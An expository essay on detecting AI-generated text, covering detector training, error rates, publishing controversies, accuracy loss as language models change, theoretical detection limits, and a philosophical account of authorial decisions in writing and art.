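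Emi and Spero combine this with hard negative mining. After a first round of training, they run the classifier on a much larger pool of human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. They make mirrors of those texts, add both to the training set, and train again, so the training set has more of the human writing that looks most like a machine's. They report that this cut false positives by orders of magnitude in areas with plenty of data, such as reviews.

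GPTZero has also become a trained classifier. Its developers' database holds more than 28 million documents, over half of them news. GPTZero classifies each document as human, AI or mixed, and scores each sentence. The mixed category removes an ambiguity in simpler detectors, where a score of 50% can mean either that half the text is generated or that the classification of the whole text is uncertain.

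Within its AI category, GPTZero has a label for human writing that a model has polished. To build training examples, Adam and colleagues had a model polish human texts, then discarded results that had changed too little or too much. The classifier correctly labeled 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts (90%), and labeled 247 as AI and 205 as human. These labels are useful because, as Dycke and colleagues found, a detector can look good or bad depending on how "generated" is defined.

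### Current error rates

The lowest published error rates come from the companies that sell the detectors. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000. It also reports that the detector misses 0.34% of generated texts and has an AUROC of 0.9916. These numbers can't all describe the same scores on the same test set, because a detector that catches 99.66% of generated texts at such a low false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

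In *Pangram 4 review*, Kharisma (2026) notes that the false-positive figure applies to long English texts written in complete sentences, and that the detector misses 5.3% of generated text in Urdu. False positives also vary by genre. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report that the previous version falsely flagged 0.01% of long-form creative writing and 0.49% of poetry, or about one poem in 200. They also warn that lists, technical manuals and templated writing are more likely to be falsely flagged. Formulaic prose is still a problem, though a much smaller one than it was for perplexity thresholds. Newer generators are also a problem, and better detection of the latest models was among the reasons for releasing version 3.3.

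GPTZero had similar results in the five-genre test, catching 97.4% to 99.7% of generated texts with a false-positive rate below 1% in every genre. In the same test, Pangram 3.1 caught 99.8% of generated essays but only 87.2% of abstracts and 88.8% of product reviews. Pangram's own card for version 3.3 reports almost no misses on academic writing. The results don't contradict each other, because the versions and texts differ, but a buyer would get a different impression from each company.

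Independent tests support the claim that the best classifiers rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a University of Chicago study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in which Pangram had near-zero error rates while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026, before Pangram 4. Its human passages were written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three frontier models wrote the generated passages. For some, they received a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. For others, they received five passages by one of the 99 writers and had to imitate the style. In the table, any verdict other than "AI" on a generated passage is a miss.

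| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain generated passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's nineteen false positives were fiction. Detectors missed the imitations much more often than the plain passages, especially in science, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations. Some of these misses were "mixed" verdicts, and counting those as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

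Finding no false positives in 495 human passages is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm Pangram's rate of one in 24,000. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many independent passages. Supporting Pangram's figure with the same confidence would take roughly 73,000 human texts with no false positives.

Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. The choice of detector changed the result for 118 of the 1,000 articles. Nobody knew the true origin of the articles, so this doesn't show which detector was wrong.

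### What classifiers learn

A classifier can be accurate without learning anything general about machine writing. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, investigated this with classifiers that use 30 measurable features, such as vocabulary size, readability and how often phrases repeat. They used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

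A classifier with two features, sentence length and vocabulary, might start by giving a text a 50% chance of being generated. Sentence length alone would raise this to 70%, vocabulary alone to 60%, and both together to 90%. Sentence length adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. Vocabulary adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values sum to the full rise of 40 points, from 50% to 90%.

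The researchers trained classifiers on datasets from two 2025 detection contests, PAN-CLEF and COLING. The PAN-CLEF texts are longer and more narrative, and much of the human writing comes from old fiction. The COLING texts are shorter and more informational, and come from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.97 on PAN-CLEF and 0.80 on COLING, but the most influential features differed markedly between the two datasets. The classifiers performed substantially worse on other domains and generators. The features that best separated human from generated text within a dataset were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and length.

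A classifier may learn what is unusual about one collection of texts. If the generated texts in it happen to have longer sentences than the old novels they are compared with, sentence length will work very well as a test there but may give the wrong answer on legal writing. Similarly, one image detector learned to recognise its training photographs and then labelled most other photographs fake.

Pangram and GPTZero are deep networks with far more training data, so these results don't show that they depend on the same features. Larger systems can still learn shortcuts. Adam and colleagues give an example from a dataset of scientific papers, where a human text is all lower case with spaces around the punctuation and a generated one has normal formatting. A network could separate texts like these without learning anything about how people write, so developers have to find and remove such differences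 before training.

More training data can help, but Thorat (2026) warns in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that combining datasets can encourage shortcuts. If one dataset supplies most of the human texts and another most of the generated ones, a network can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Adding hand-picked features doesn't reliably help either. Mady and colleagues trained a network on 1.55 million texts and tried adding 30 measures of style, readability and predictability. The measures made no difference on familiar kinds of text and made the detector worse on unfamiliar ones.

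To explain individual results, GPTZero's Deep Scan feature estimates how much each sentence contributed to the verdict. In a test on 100 documents, removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the AI score. Deep Scan helps a teacher see which sentences drove the result, but it doesn't establish what patterns the network detected in them or whether the same patterns would indicate AI writing in another genre.

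### The cancellation of *Shy Girl*

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and discontinued the British one. Ballard had self-published it in February 2025, and Hachette released it in the UK that November. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had complained for months about the prose and a lack of depth. Hachette acted shortly after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use.

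A test by Max Spero, a founder of Pangram, suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The newspaper's own analysis, which used several detection tools, found too many melodramatic adjectives, frequent lists of three, and gaps in logic. The gaps in logic are closer to missing authorial decisions than to anything perplexity measures. Some researchers try to detect AI from plot and character instead of wording.

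Ballard denies using AI and told the Times that someone who edited the book had used it without her knowledge. The Pangram result can't settle this, because the 78% is an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated, not the probability that Ballard used AI. Even if the estimate is exactly right, either Ballard or an editor could have used AI to produce that text. The result also doesn't show whether a model invented the scenes or reworded ones that Ballard had already written.

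Hachette said it had investigated at length, so it may not have based its decision on a score. But the decision hurt Ballard badly, and a writer in her position has few ways to answer the charge. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked Publishers Weekly how authors who haven't used AI will prove that their writing is human.

In November 2026, the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, from submission after a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram, which suggested it might be AI-generated. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being cancelled include a two-book sale in Germany and offers in Holland and Italy. O'Connor Mertens says she wrote the book herself and has 11 drafts. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*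 (2026) adds that she has handwritten notes and research. Drafts and notes can show which alternatives a writer considered and rejected, but Pangram scored only the manuscript.

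## What happens to these detectors when generators improve?

Detectors lose accuracy as generators change, for three separate reasons. Developers fix habits that users dislike, and training brings output closer to human work as a whole, neither of which requires any intent to deceive. The third reason is that some people deliberately alter output so that detectors will miss it.

### Fixing habits that users dislike

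The em dash is the best-known example in text. ChatGPT used it so often that readers began to treat it as a sign of AI, and asking the model to stop didn't reliably work. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Digital Trends that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". He didn't name a model, but Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* links the change to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published two days before Altman's post, describes that model as better at following instructions. Gizmodo adds that the default didn't change, so at that point ChatGPT used fewer em dashes only for people who asked.

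The default was very different by September 2026. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT, so an em dash is now evidence against Astra having written a text. Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people do, so they don't help distinguish its writing from a person's.

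Some users probably wanted the dashes gone to hide their use of AI. The German news site heise notes in *Sam Altman* that the dashes could embarrass people who had passed off a chatbot's text as their own. But a developer has an ordinary reason to remove a tic that customers complain about, whatever their motives.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a cleaner case, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit spread to responses without it. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which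 had already started training. The post treats the habit as a fault of style and doesn't mention detection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list similar fixes, such as fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…" and fewer responses with too many bullet points.

Each fix to a generator removes something a detector may have learned to spot, but new habits replace the old ones. Druck found about 3,700 words, phrases and patterns that Astra overuses, slightly more than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of the total. Sol writes "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra writes "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Eleven well-known signs of AI writing, such as "delve", have become 21% to 50% weaker, depending on the model family. Someone who relies on a published list of giveaways will do worse each year, even though thousands of giveaways remain.

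### Moving closer to human work

A language model predicts human text best when its probabilities match those of human writers, so better training brings its output closer to human work, even if its developers never consider detectors. The same is true of image generators trained on real pictures. Later training for style or helpfulness can move the output away from human work again, as it did with the goblins.

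The evidence is mixed on which effect is stronger. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) estimated the distance between human and generated text for several models and found that it shrank as the models became more advanced. Newer measurements of word choice differ by developer. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the divergence between Claude's vocabulary and that of human writers fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still uses 2,548 words, phrases and patterns at least twice as often as people do. OpenAI's models have moved in the opposite direction, and Druck found that Astra's vocabulary is further from human writing than that of GPT-4.1, released in 2025. Word choice is only one part of writing, but these measurements show no steady convergence across the industry.

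### Altering output to avoid detection

Deliberate changes to a generator can make its text much harder to detect. Chakrabarty and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected texts, cut detection of its creative writing from 97% to 3%. Detectors can also fail badly when nobody is trying to avoid them, as a large test on scientific writing showed.

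### New models and scientific screening

In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its position paper track and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested how well such screening works as one model replaces another in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*.

The researchers took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, with equal numbers from the health, life, physical and social sciences. They had 23 model versions reduce each abstract to a list of points and then expand the list into a new abstract. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. The study doesn't cover Claude or Gemini.

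The researchers trained their own detectors by fine-tuning a small language model on originals and rewrites. They converted all texts to the same typography so that a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting curly quotation marks. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. But text from a new model usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also trained detectors only on a developer's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these detectors still caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites. They did much worse on the other two. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3.8% of those by its successor in the study,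 Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5. Allowing a higher false positive rate of 5% raised these figures only to 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer and 57.9% for GPT-5.

The age of a detector was a poor guide to whether it would fail. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later. Vocabulary was a better guide. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference between two versions' vocabularies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the shares of word $w$ in the two versions' rewrites and $M(w)$ is the average of those shares, then

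$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when two models use each word at the same rate and 1 when they have no words in common. Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". If one writes "show" 90% of the time and the other writes it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.53.

Across the 253 pairs of versions, the more the two vocabularies diverged, the worse detection carried over from one version to the other (rank correlation −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Controlling for the time between releases barely weakened this correlation. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary was furthest from that of any predecessor. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but the performance of a second detector, which used only word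 frequencies, collapsed at the same two versions.

Detectors trained on newer models also failed on text from older ones. Those trained on any of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A journal can't simply switch to the newest detector, because its submissions may include text from older models.

To remedy this, Nakajima and Mizuno tried several ways of covering all 23 versions at once. The table gives the percentage of rewrites each approach caught and the percentage of human abstracts it flagged.

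| Approach | GPT-5 caught | Muse-Glimmer caught | Human abstracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the developer's earlier versions | 26.6 | 3.8 | 1 (set in advance) |
| Trained on the version itself | 100.0 | 97.4 | 1 (set in advance) |
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 100.0 | 98.6 | 11.9 |
| 23 detectors with a shared threshold | 99.4 | 83.6 | 1.1 |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 95.8 | 66.2 | 0.8 |

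Running 23 detectors side by side catches nearly everything but wrongly flags about one human abstract in eight, because a mistake by any one detector is enough to flag an abstract. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts and the mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate would be $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or about 21%. The actual rate is lower because the detectors often flag the same abstracts, but it would still grow with each new model. A single detector trained on everything avoids this but misses a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, even though its training data included some. Training it on all the available rewrites, instead of one per paper, didn't help.

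Nakajima and Mizuno also sent texts to Pangram 3.3.2, the same version that Epoch AI tested. It flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, which supports the company's claim that false positives are rare. But it missed about a third of the rewrites by labelling them fully human, with miss rates ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. An "AI-assisted" label counted as a detection. Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, so an author's chance of getting away with undisclosed AI use depended partly on the field.

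These rewrites contain findings that human scientists had already reported, so they are a harder test than text a model makes up from a short prompt. When the researchers asked models only to make an abstract clearer, even detectors trained on the right version caught a median of 75.9%, though these detectors had far less training data. The sharp drops for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer also appeared with that prompt.

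### How quickly accuracy returns

Retraining a detector works well once its developer has text from the new model. Training on only 3,164 of Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites raised detection from 3.8% to 97.4%, and with 396 rewrites it reached 84.6%. Retraining had a similar effect on the image detectors that Ding and colleagues tested, at least for generators in the new training set.

Most of the delay comes from noticing the problem, collecting the text and releasing an update. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found in *Hitting a Moving Target* that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's abstracts as AI or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's performance rose sharply with version 3.3.2 in May. The company reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's output at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that their prompt or the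 length of the texts may explain the disagreement. If their figure is right, a university or journal using Pangram would have missed most such abstracts for about two months.

Ren and colleagues propose shortening this delay with test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from the texts it receives. The method relies on homogeneity, the tendency of generated texts to resemble one another. They cite two professors who asked students to admit to unauthorised AI use and received an unusually large share of replies containing the phrase "sincerely apologize". Although a single such reply would prove nothing, the repetition across many replies looks suspicious.

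Their main method needs a collection of known human texts and a batch of incoming texts whose origin is unknown. It looks for the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f\; P_{\text{incoming}}(f = \text{human}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{known human}}(f = \text{human}) = 1$$

The classifier must accept every known human text while accepting as few of the incoming texts as possible. Suppose 700 of 1,000 incoming texts are human and 300 come from a new model. The 700 resemble the known human texts, so the classifier can't reject them without also rejecting texts it has to accept. It can reject the 300 without labels if something sets them apart. In practice, the program estimates what share of the batch is human, sets aside that share of the batch by picking the most human-looking texts, trains the classifier on the rest as if they were generated, and repeats.

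Ren and colleagues tested this on single sentences from scientific abstracts. An ordinary detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences from another model, gpt-oss-120b. The adaptive detectors did nearly as well as one trained on labelled text from the new model, and sometimes better. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so a company could update such a detector often.

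The method needs a batch of texts, so it can't help a teacher with one suspicious essay. It also assumes that incoming human texts resemble the known ones, and human writing changes too. After 2022, nobody can be sure that a text from the web is human, so detectors rely on older examples. To test the effect, Ren and colleagues imagined that AI writing had become common in 2010 and trained a detector on human text from that year only. It mistook 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 for AI writing, and 26.6% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is generated gave an estimate of 15.1% for sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true figure was presumably close to zero.

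A version of the adaptive method that starts from known AI text stayed much more accurate on human writing, recognising about 90% of it in both years, but it detected generated text less well. Pangram's estimate of AI use in 2025 abstracts was close to the adaptive method's, so a large commercial detector may still work despite the drift, at least for now. Keeping it working may require paying people to write under supervision, but Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing differs from writing in general.

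### Who moves first

The contest between detector developers and people who alter text to evade detection can fairly be called an arms race. The developer moves first by releasing a detector. Between updates, anyone can keep revising a text until the detector labels it "human". Ren and colleagues argue that the detector needs to move last instead, by adapting to each batch of text it receives.

The phrase doesn't suit ordinary model releases, because companies release models for their own reasons and detector developers then have to catch up. The detectors did worse on Meta's Muse-Glimmer than on any other version Nakajima and Mizuno tested, though nothing in their results suggests that Meta designed it to avoid detection. Most of the work of keeping detectors current is closer to maintenance and can follow a schedule. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing each new model's vocabulary with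 that of earlier models, which requires only a sample of the new model's output, and rechecking detectors when the difference is large. A conference that plans to reject papers based on a detector's result could ask for that check first.

### The limit for any detector

Better maintenance can't help if there is nothing left to detect. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out a ceiling on the AUROC of any possible detector:

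$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + TV - \tfrac{TV^2}{2}$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, which also sets Schnell's limit on the error rate. Any property a text could have, such as containing the word "delve" or having a certain mix of sentence lengths, occurs in some share of generated texts and some share of human texts. $TV$ is the largest difference between those two shares for any property, however complicated.

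The formula follows from treating "the detector flags this text" as one of those properties. The detection rate can then exceed the false-positive rate by at most $TV$, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-TV} (x + TV)\,dx + TV = \tfrac{1}{2} + TV - \tfrac{TV^2}{2}$$

At $TV = 0.8$, the ceiling is 0.98. If $TV$ falls to 0.2, the ceiling drops to $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68$, and no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch more than 21% of generated texts.

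Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that this is too pessimistic, because a detector may have more than one short text to examine. Suppose some property appears in 60% of generated texts and 40% of human ones, so that $TV = 0.2$ if no other property separates them better. Guessing from a single text is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent texts from the same source, guessing "generated" if at least 13 have the property is right about 85% of the time. With 101 texts, the same majority rule is right about 98% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance between sets of generated texts and sets of human ones approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts in each set grows.

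A long text can work like many short ones, although the gain may be smaller because its sentences are not independent. For social media, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several posts by the same author. This helps little when a teacher has only one short essay. It also helps little when a student wrote some assignments alone and generated others, because extra samples help only if they share an origin.

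Current detectors seem to be far from the limit on the texts in these studies. A detector can catch 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites while flagging 1% of human abstracts only if $TV$ is at least about 0.96. The older detectors caught only 3.8% because they had learned the wrong differences, even though many others were there to find.

Detection from the text alone becomes impossible only if the two distributions become identical. $TV$ is then 0, the ceiling is 0.5, and more samples don't help. Being identical is a much stricter condition than being equally good. A model could write as well as any novelist and still slightly favour certain words, and enough of its writing would reveal this. Developers can also use a watermark to keep the distributions different. If the distributions did match completely, neither Pangram nor a reader looking for missing decisions could do better than chance,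 because $TV$ covers every property of a text, including whether its details look chosen.

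## What is an authorial decision?

The idea of looking for missing choices came from an argument about whether AI can make art. The best-known form of that argument comes from the science-fiction writers Neal Stephenson and Ted Chiang.

In *Neal Stephenson's AI Predictions* (Wong, 2024), Stephenson explained why he had called the output of generative AI "hollow and uninteresting". He said that a painting dabbed laboriously onto a canvas may be bad, but at least it results from "a whole lot of micro-decisions". The painter exercises judgment with every stroke, and Stephenson found that judgment missing from AI pictures. His post *Idea having is not art* makes a similar point about people who offer novelists an idea for a book in return for a share of the proceeds. Someone could have brought Leonardo the idea of a seated woman with an enigmatic smile, but it would have been worthless next to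 the finished painting, in which each brushstroke reflects a small decision.

Six months after the interview, Chiang (2024) estimated in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices, because a writer makes a choice about almost every word. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the generator has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which gives bland prose, or imitate one writer, which gives a derivative story. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence in a thriller with another of the same meaning and keep the book as entertaining.

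Both men wrote about what art is, and most of the replies addressed the same question. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, countered that AI art is real but not revolutionary. *AI can’t make art, only you can* emphasizes the artist's role in giving the choices meaning. Agreeing with any of these positions would not tell a reader whether a particular story was AI-generated.

Detection also requires that missing choices leave visible signs, and one of Chiang's own examples shows that they may not. During the Paris Olympics, Google ran a commercial in which a father has its model Gemini write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Chiang objects that the letter isn't heartfelt, but he also says that if the girl had written it herself, nobody could have distinguished it from countless others. His remarks on photography better support the idea of detection. He says that a photographer's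 choices may be hard to put into words, but that anyone who compares an amateur's pictures with a professional's can see the difference.

### A definition

A detail of a work results from an authorial decision if it meets three conditions:

- There were alternatives. The maker could have left the detail out or made it differently.
- The maker took one of the alternatives for a reason. A slip of the pen has a cause but no reason.
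- The reason connects to the rest of the work or to its purpose. A painter who makes a door blue because the green has run out has a reason, but it has nothing to do with the picture.

Suppose a novelist mentions two cups on a widower's draining board. She could have written one cup or none, but she chose two because he still makes tea for his wife, and in the last chapter he puts one of the cups away. A generator might write the same sentence because kitchens in its training texts often contain two cups, with nothing later in the story depending on the number. To tell which happened, a reader has to compare the sentence with the rest of the book.

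### Asking why

The second condition relies on the notion of a reason. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a noise startled him can say why it happened, but he is giving a cause rather than a reason for acting. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question.

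In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to refill a house's water supply, and refills it to poison the people inside. Each step is the answer to "Why?" asked about the one before. Anscombe argues that calling an action intentional places it in an order of this kind, rather than reporting an extra feature that accompanied it, such as an inner act of deciding. A painter's work can have the same order. He dabs on white paint to make a highlight, adds the highlight to make a teapot look round, and makes the teapot look round because the picture is about how ordinary objects feel in the hand. The dab of white counts as an authorial decision because this order connects it to the point of the picture.

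People also do things for no particular reason, and Anscombe accepts this as an answer to "Why?". She compares it to answering "None" when somebody asks how much money you have in your pocket. O'Brien disagrees in *Actions and questions*, arguing that asking someone why she is raising her hand presupposes that she has a reason, so replying "no reason" corrects that assumption instead of answering the question. O'Brien concludes that people do some intentional actions, such as idly drumming their fingers, for no reason.

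Whoever is right, a doodle in the corner of a drawing can be intentional without being an authorial decision as defined here. Human work contains many such details, so one unexplained detail is weak evidence of AI generation. Anscombe adds that if "For no particular reason" were the only answer people ever gave, there would be no such thing as intentional action. Similarly, it becomes reasonable to suspect a picture when a viewer asks about one detail after another and keeps failing to find a reason.

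### Reconstructing reasons without the maker

A viewer usually can't ask the maker anything. Art historians have the same difficulty with dead painters, and Michael Baxandall's book *Patterns of Intention* (1985) describes a way around it. Baxandall uses "intention" to mean a relationship between a picture and its circumstances, rather than a particular mental event in the painter's head, as he explains in a passage from the book included in The Open University's *Intentionality*. caa.reviews describes his "triangle of re-enactment", whose corners are the task, the resources the maker's culture offered, and a description of the finished object. The historian moves between the three until the object's form makes sense.

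Piero della Francesca's *Baptism* shows how this works. Three angels stand prominently in the left foreground, oddly separate from the main event. One scholar took them for a reference to the Trinity and another for an allusion to the marriage feast at Cana. Nicholas Penny, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, praises Baxandall's plainer explanation. Earlier Baptisms usually included angels holding a robe for Christ, but most of those pictures were horizontal, while Piero was painting a tall altarpiece. The angels had a part in the story, so he couldn't push them into the background, and he used a tree to separate them from the main action. A viewer who knows something about what altarpieces were for and what earlier ones looked like can follow this reasoning without a letter from Piero.

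The method can also go wrong. Baxandall was puzzled by several features of Chardin's *A Lady Taking Tea*, including a flattened-looking teapot and uneven sharpness across the picture. He explained them through eighteenth-century theories of perception that go back to Newton and Locke. Penny replies that teapots are notoriously hard to draw, and that the uneven sharpness draws attention to the texture of the paint. He thinks some faint lines on the wall are the remains of a failed attempt to show the corner of the room. If Penny is right, Baxandall, despite his learning, gave a philosophical explanation for what was partly a difficulty with drawing.

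In *Interpreting Art* (2022), Rose finds that art historians of every school write as if they had read the artist's mind, even those who deny that anyone can. One critic ended an essay on the photographer Deana Lawson by presenting his own interpretation as what Lawson "understands", although Lawson had apparently helped to keep the essay out of a book about her work. A generous viewer could similarly invent reasons for the details of a generated picture. Viewers could also miss real reasons because they are impatient or don't know the kind of work they are looking at, such as an altarpiece.

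### Effort, skill and quality

Making authorial decisions is different from working hard. A novelist can find the right word in a second, and someone else can spend a week shading bricks without deciding anything about them. A commenter on Stephenson's post points out that the sculptor Donald Judd had factories make parts of his installations and employees assemble much of the work. Judd made the decisions but did little of the labour. Chiang's claim that writing deserves attention only if its writer put effort into it is about what is worth reading, which is a separate matter.

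Skill is also different from decisions. If Penny is right about the teapot, Chardin had a reason to paint it but some trouble drawing it. A generator can produce the opposite, a perfectly drawn teapot that nobody had a reason to include. A work full of decisions can still be bad. A poet who picks every image to fit a theme may pick the most obvious one each time, and the poem will be dull even though a reader can explain every line.

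### The "burn the ships" poster

The amount of detail in a work is the easiest thing to mistake for decisions, because the two used to occur together. Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, gave an example in August 2026 when he judged a $1,000 poster competition that allowed AI images.

The first entry took up a phrase he had written about, "burn the ships". It refers to Hernán Cortés, who destroyed his own ships in Mexico (he actually scuttled them) so that his men could only go forward. Pueyo was impressed at first. The poster had edges like old parchment, the newsletter's own teal and gold, and lines in the water that looked like a topographic map. Then he looked more closely and noticed several oddities:

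- The man wears what looks like English clothing from the 1800s, though the conquistadors were Spaniards of the 1500s.
- The ship has somehow got a long way inland.
- The dragon mixes Western and Eastern styles and seems to have a second tail.
- The man is walking towards the ships.

The second tail, if it is one, is a glitch, and the clothing is a historical error that a careless human illustrator could easily make. The man's direction is the best example of a missing decision, because there is nothing impossible or even unusual about a man walking towards ships. But the phrase means giving up any chance of going back, and walking towards the ships suggests the opposite. Pueyo argues that anyone who understood the phrase well enough to build a poster around it would have shown him walking away from them.

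That is probably right, though a defender could say that the man is going to set the fire or is taking a last look. A torch in his hand would strongly support this reading, but the clothing, the dragon and the ship's position make it less likely, since they suggest that nobody checked the details against the subject.

Pueyo describes such pictures as having visual density without "intention density". Visual density is how much there is to see, and intention density is how much of it somebody thought about. When artists had to add every element by hand, intricate detail was a fair sign of thought, and viewers learned to treat it as one. A generator can add a hundred more details with almost no effort from its user, so detail is no longer a reliable sign of thought. He thinks this is why people feel cheated by AI images when they look closely.

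In Pueyo's competition, some AI posters would have passed a test for missing decisions and at least one human-made poster would have failed. The winner, an entrant named Igor, submitted seven concepts that Pueyo discusses among the AI posters. Pueyo found a purpose for everything in five of them, though he also found them slightly too simple. It seems that a person using a generator can avoid purposeless details by asking for a simpler image. Some human-made posters did worse. One showed a deer in colours that Pueyo could find no meaning in, and the artist's description only partly helped. However, Pueyo often knew or assumed that a poster was AI before he criticised its details.

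### Writers who don't feel themselves choosing

Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, objects that some pages come to a writer without conscious effort. The illustrator Christoph Niemann, whom Willison (2025) quotes, similarly describes starting with a rough goal, getting lost, and finding new ideas in the unexpected turns. It sounds odd to say that a writer made ten thousand choices if they didn't consider ten thousand words one at a time.

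Chiang counts unconscious choices too, and Anscombe's account explains how a choice can be unconscious. A writer can have a reason without thinking of it at the time. A novelist who wrote a chapter in a rush can reread it and say why the letter arrives on a Tuesday. If she can't, she may change the day, though leaving it unchanged after rereading is also a choice.

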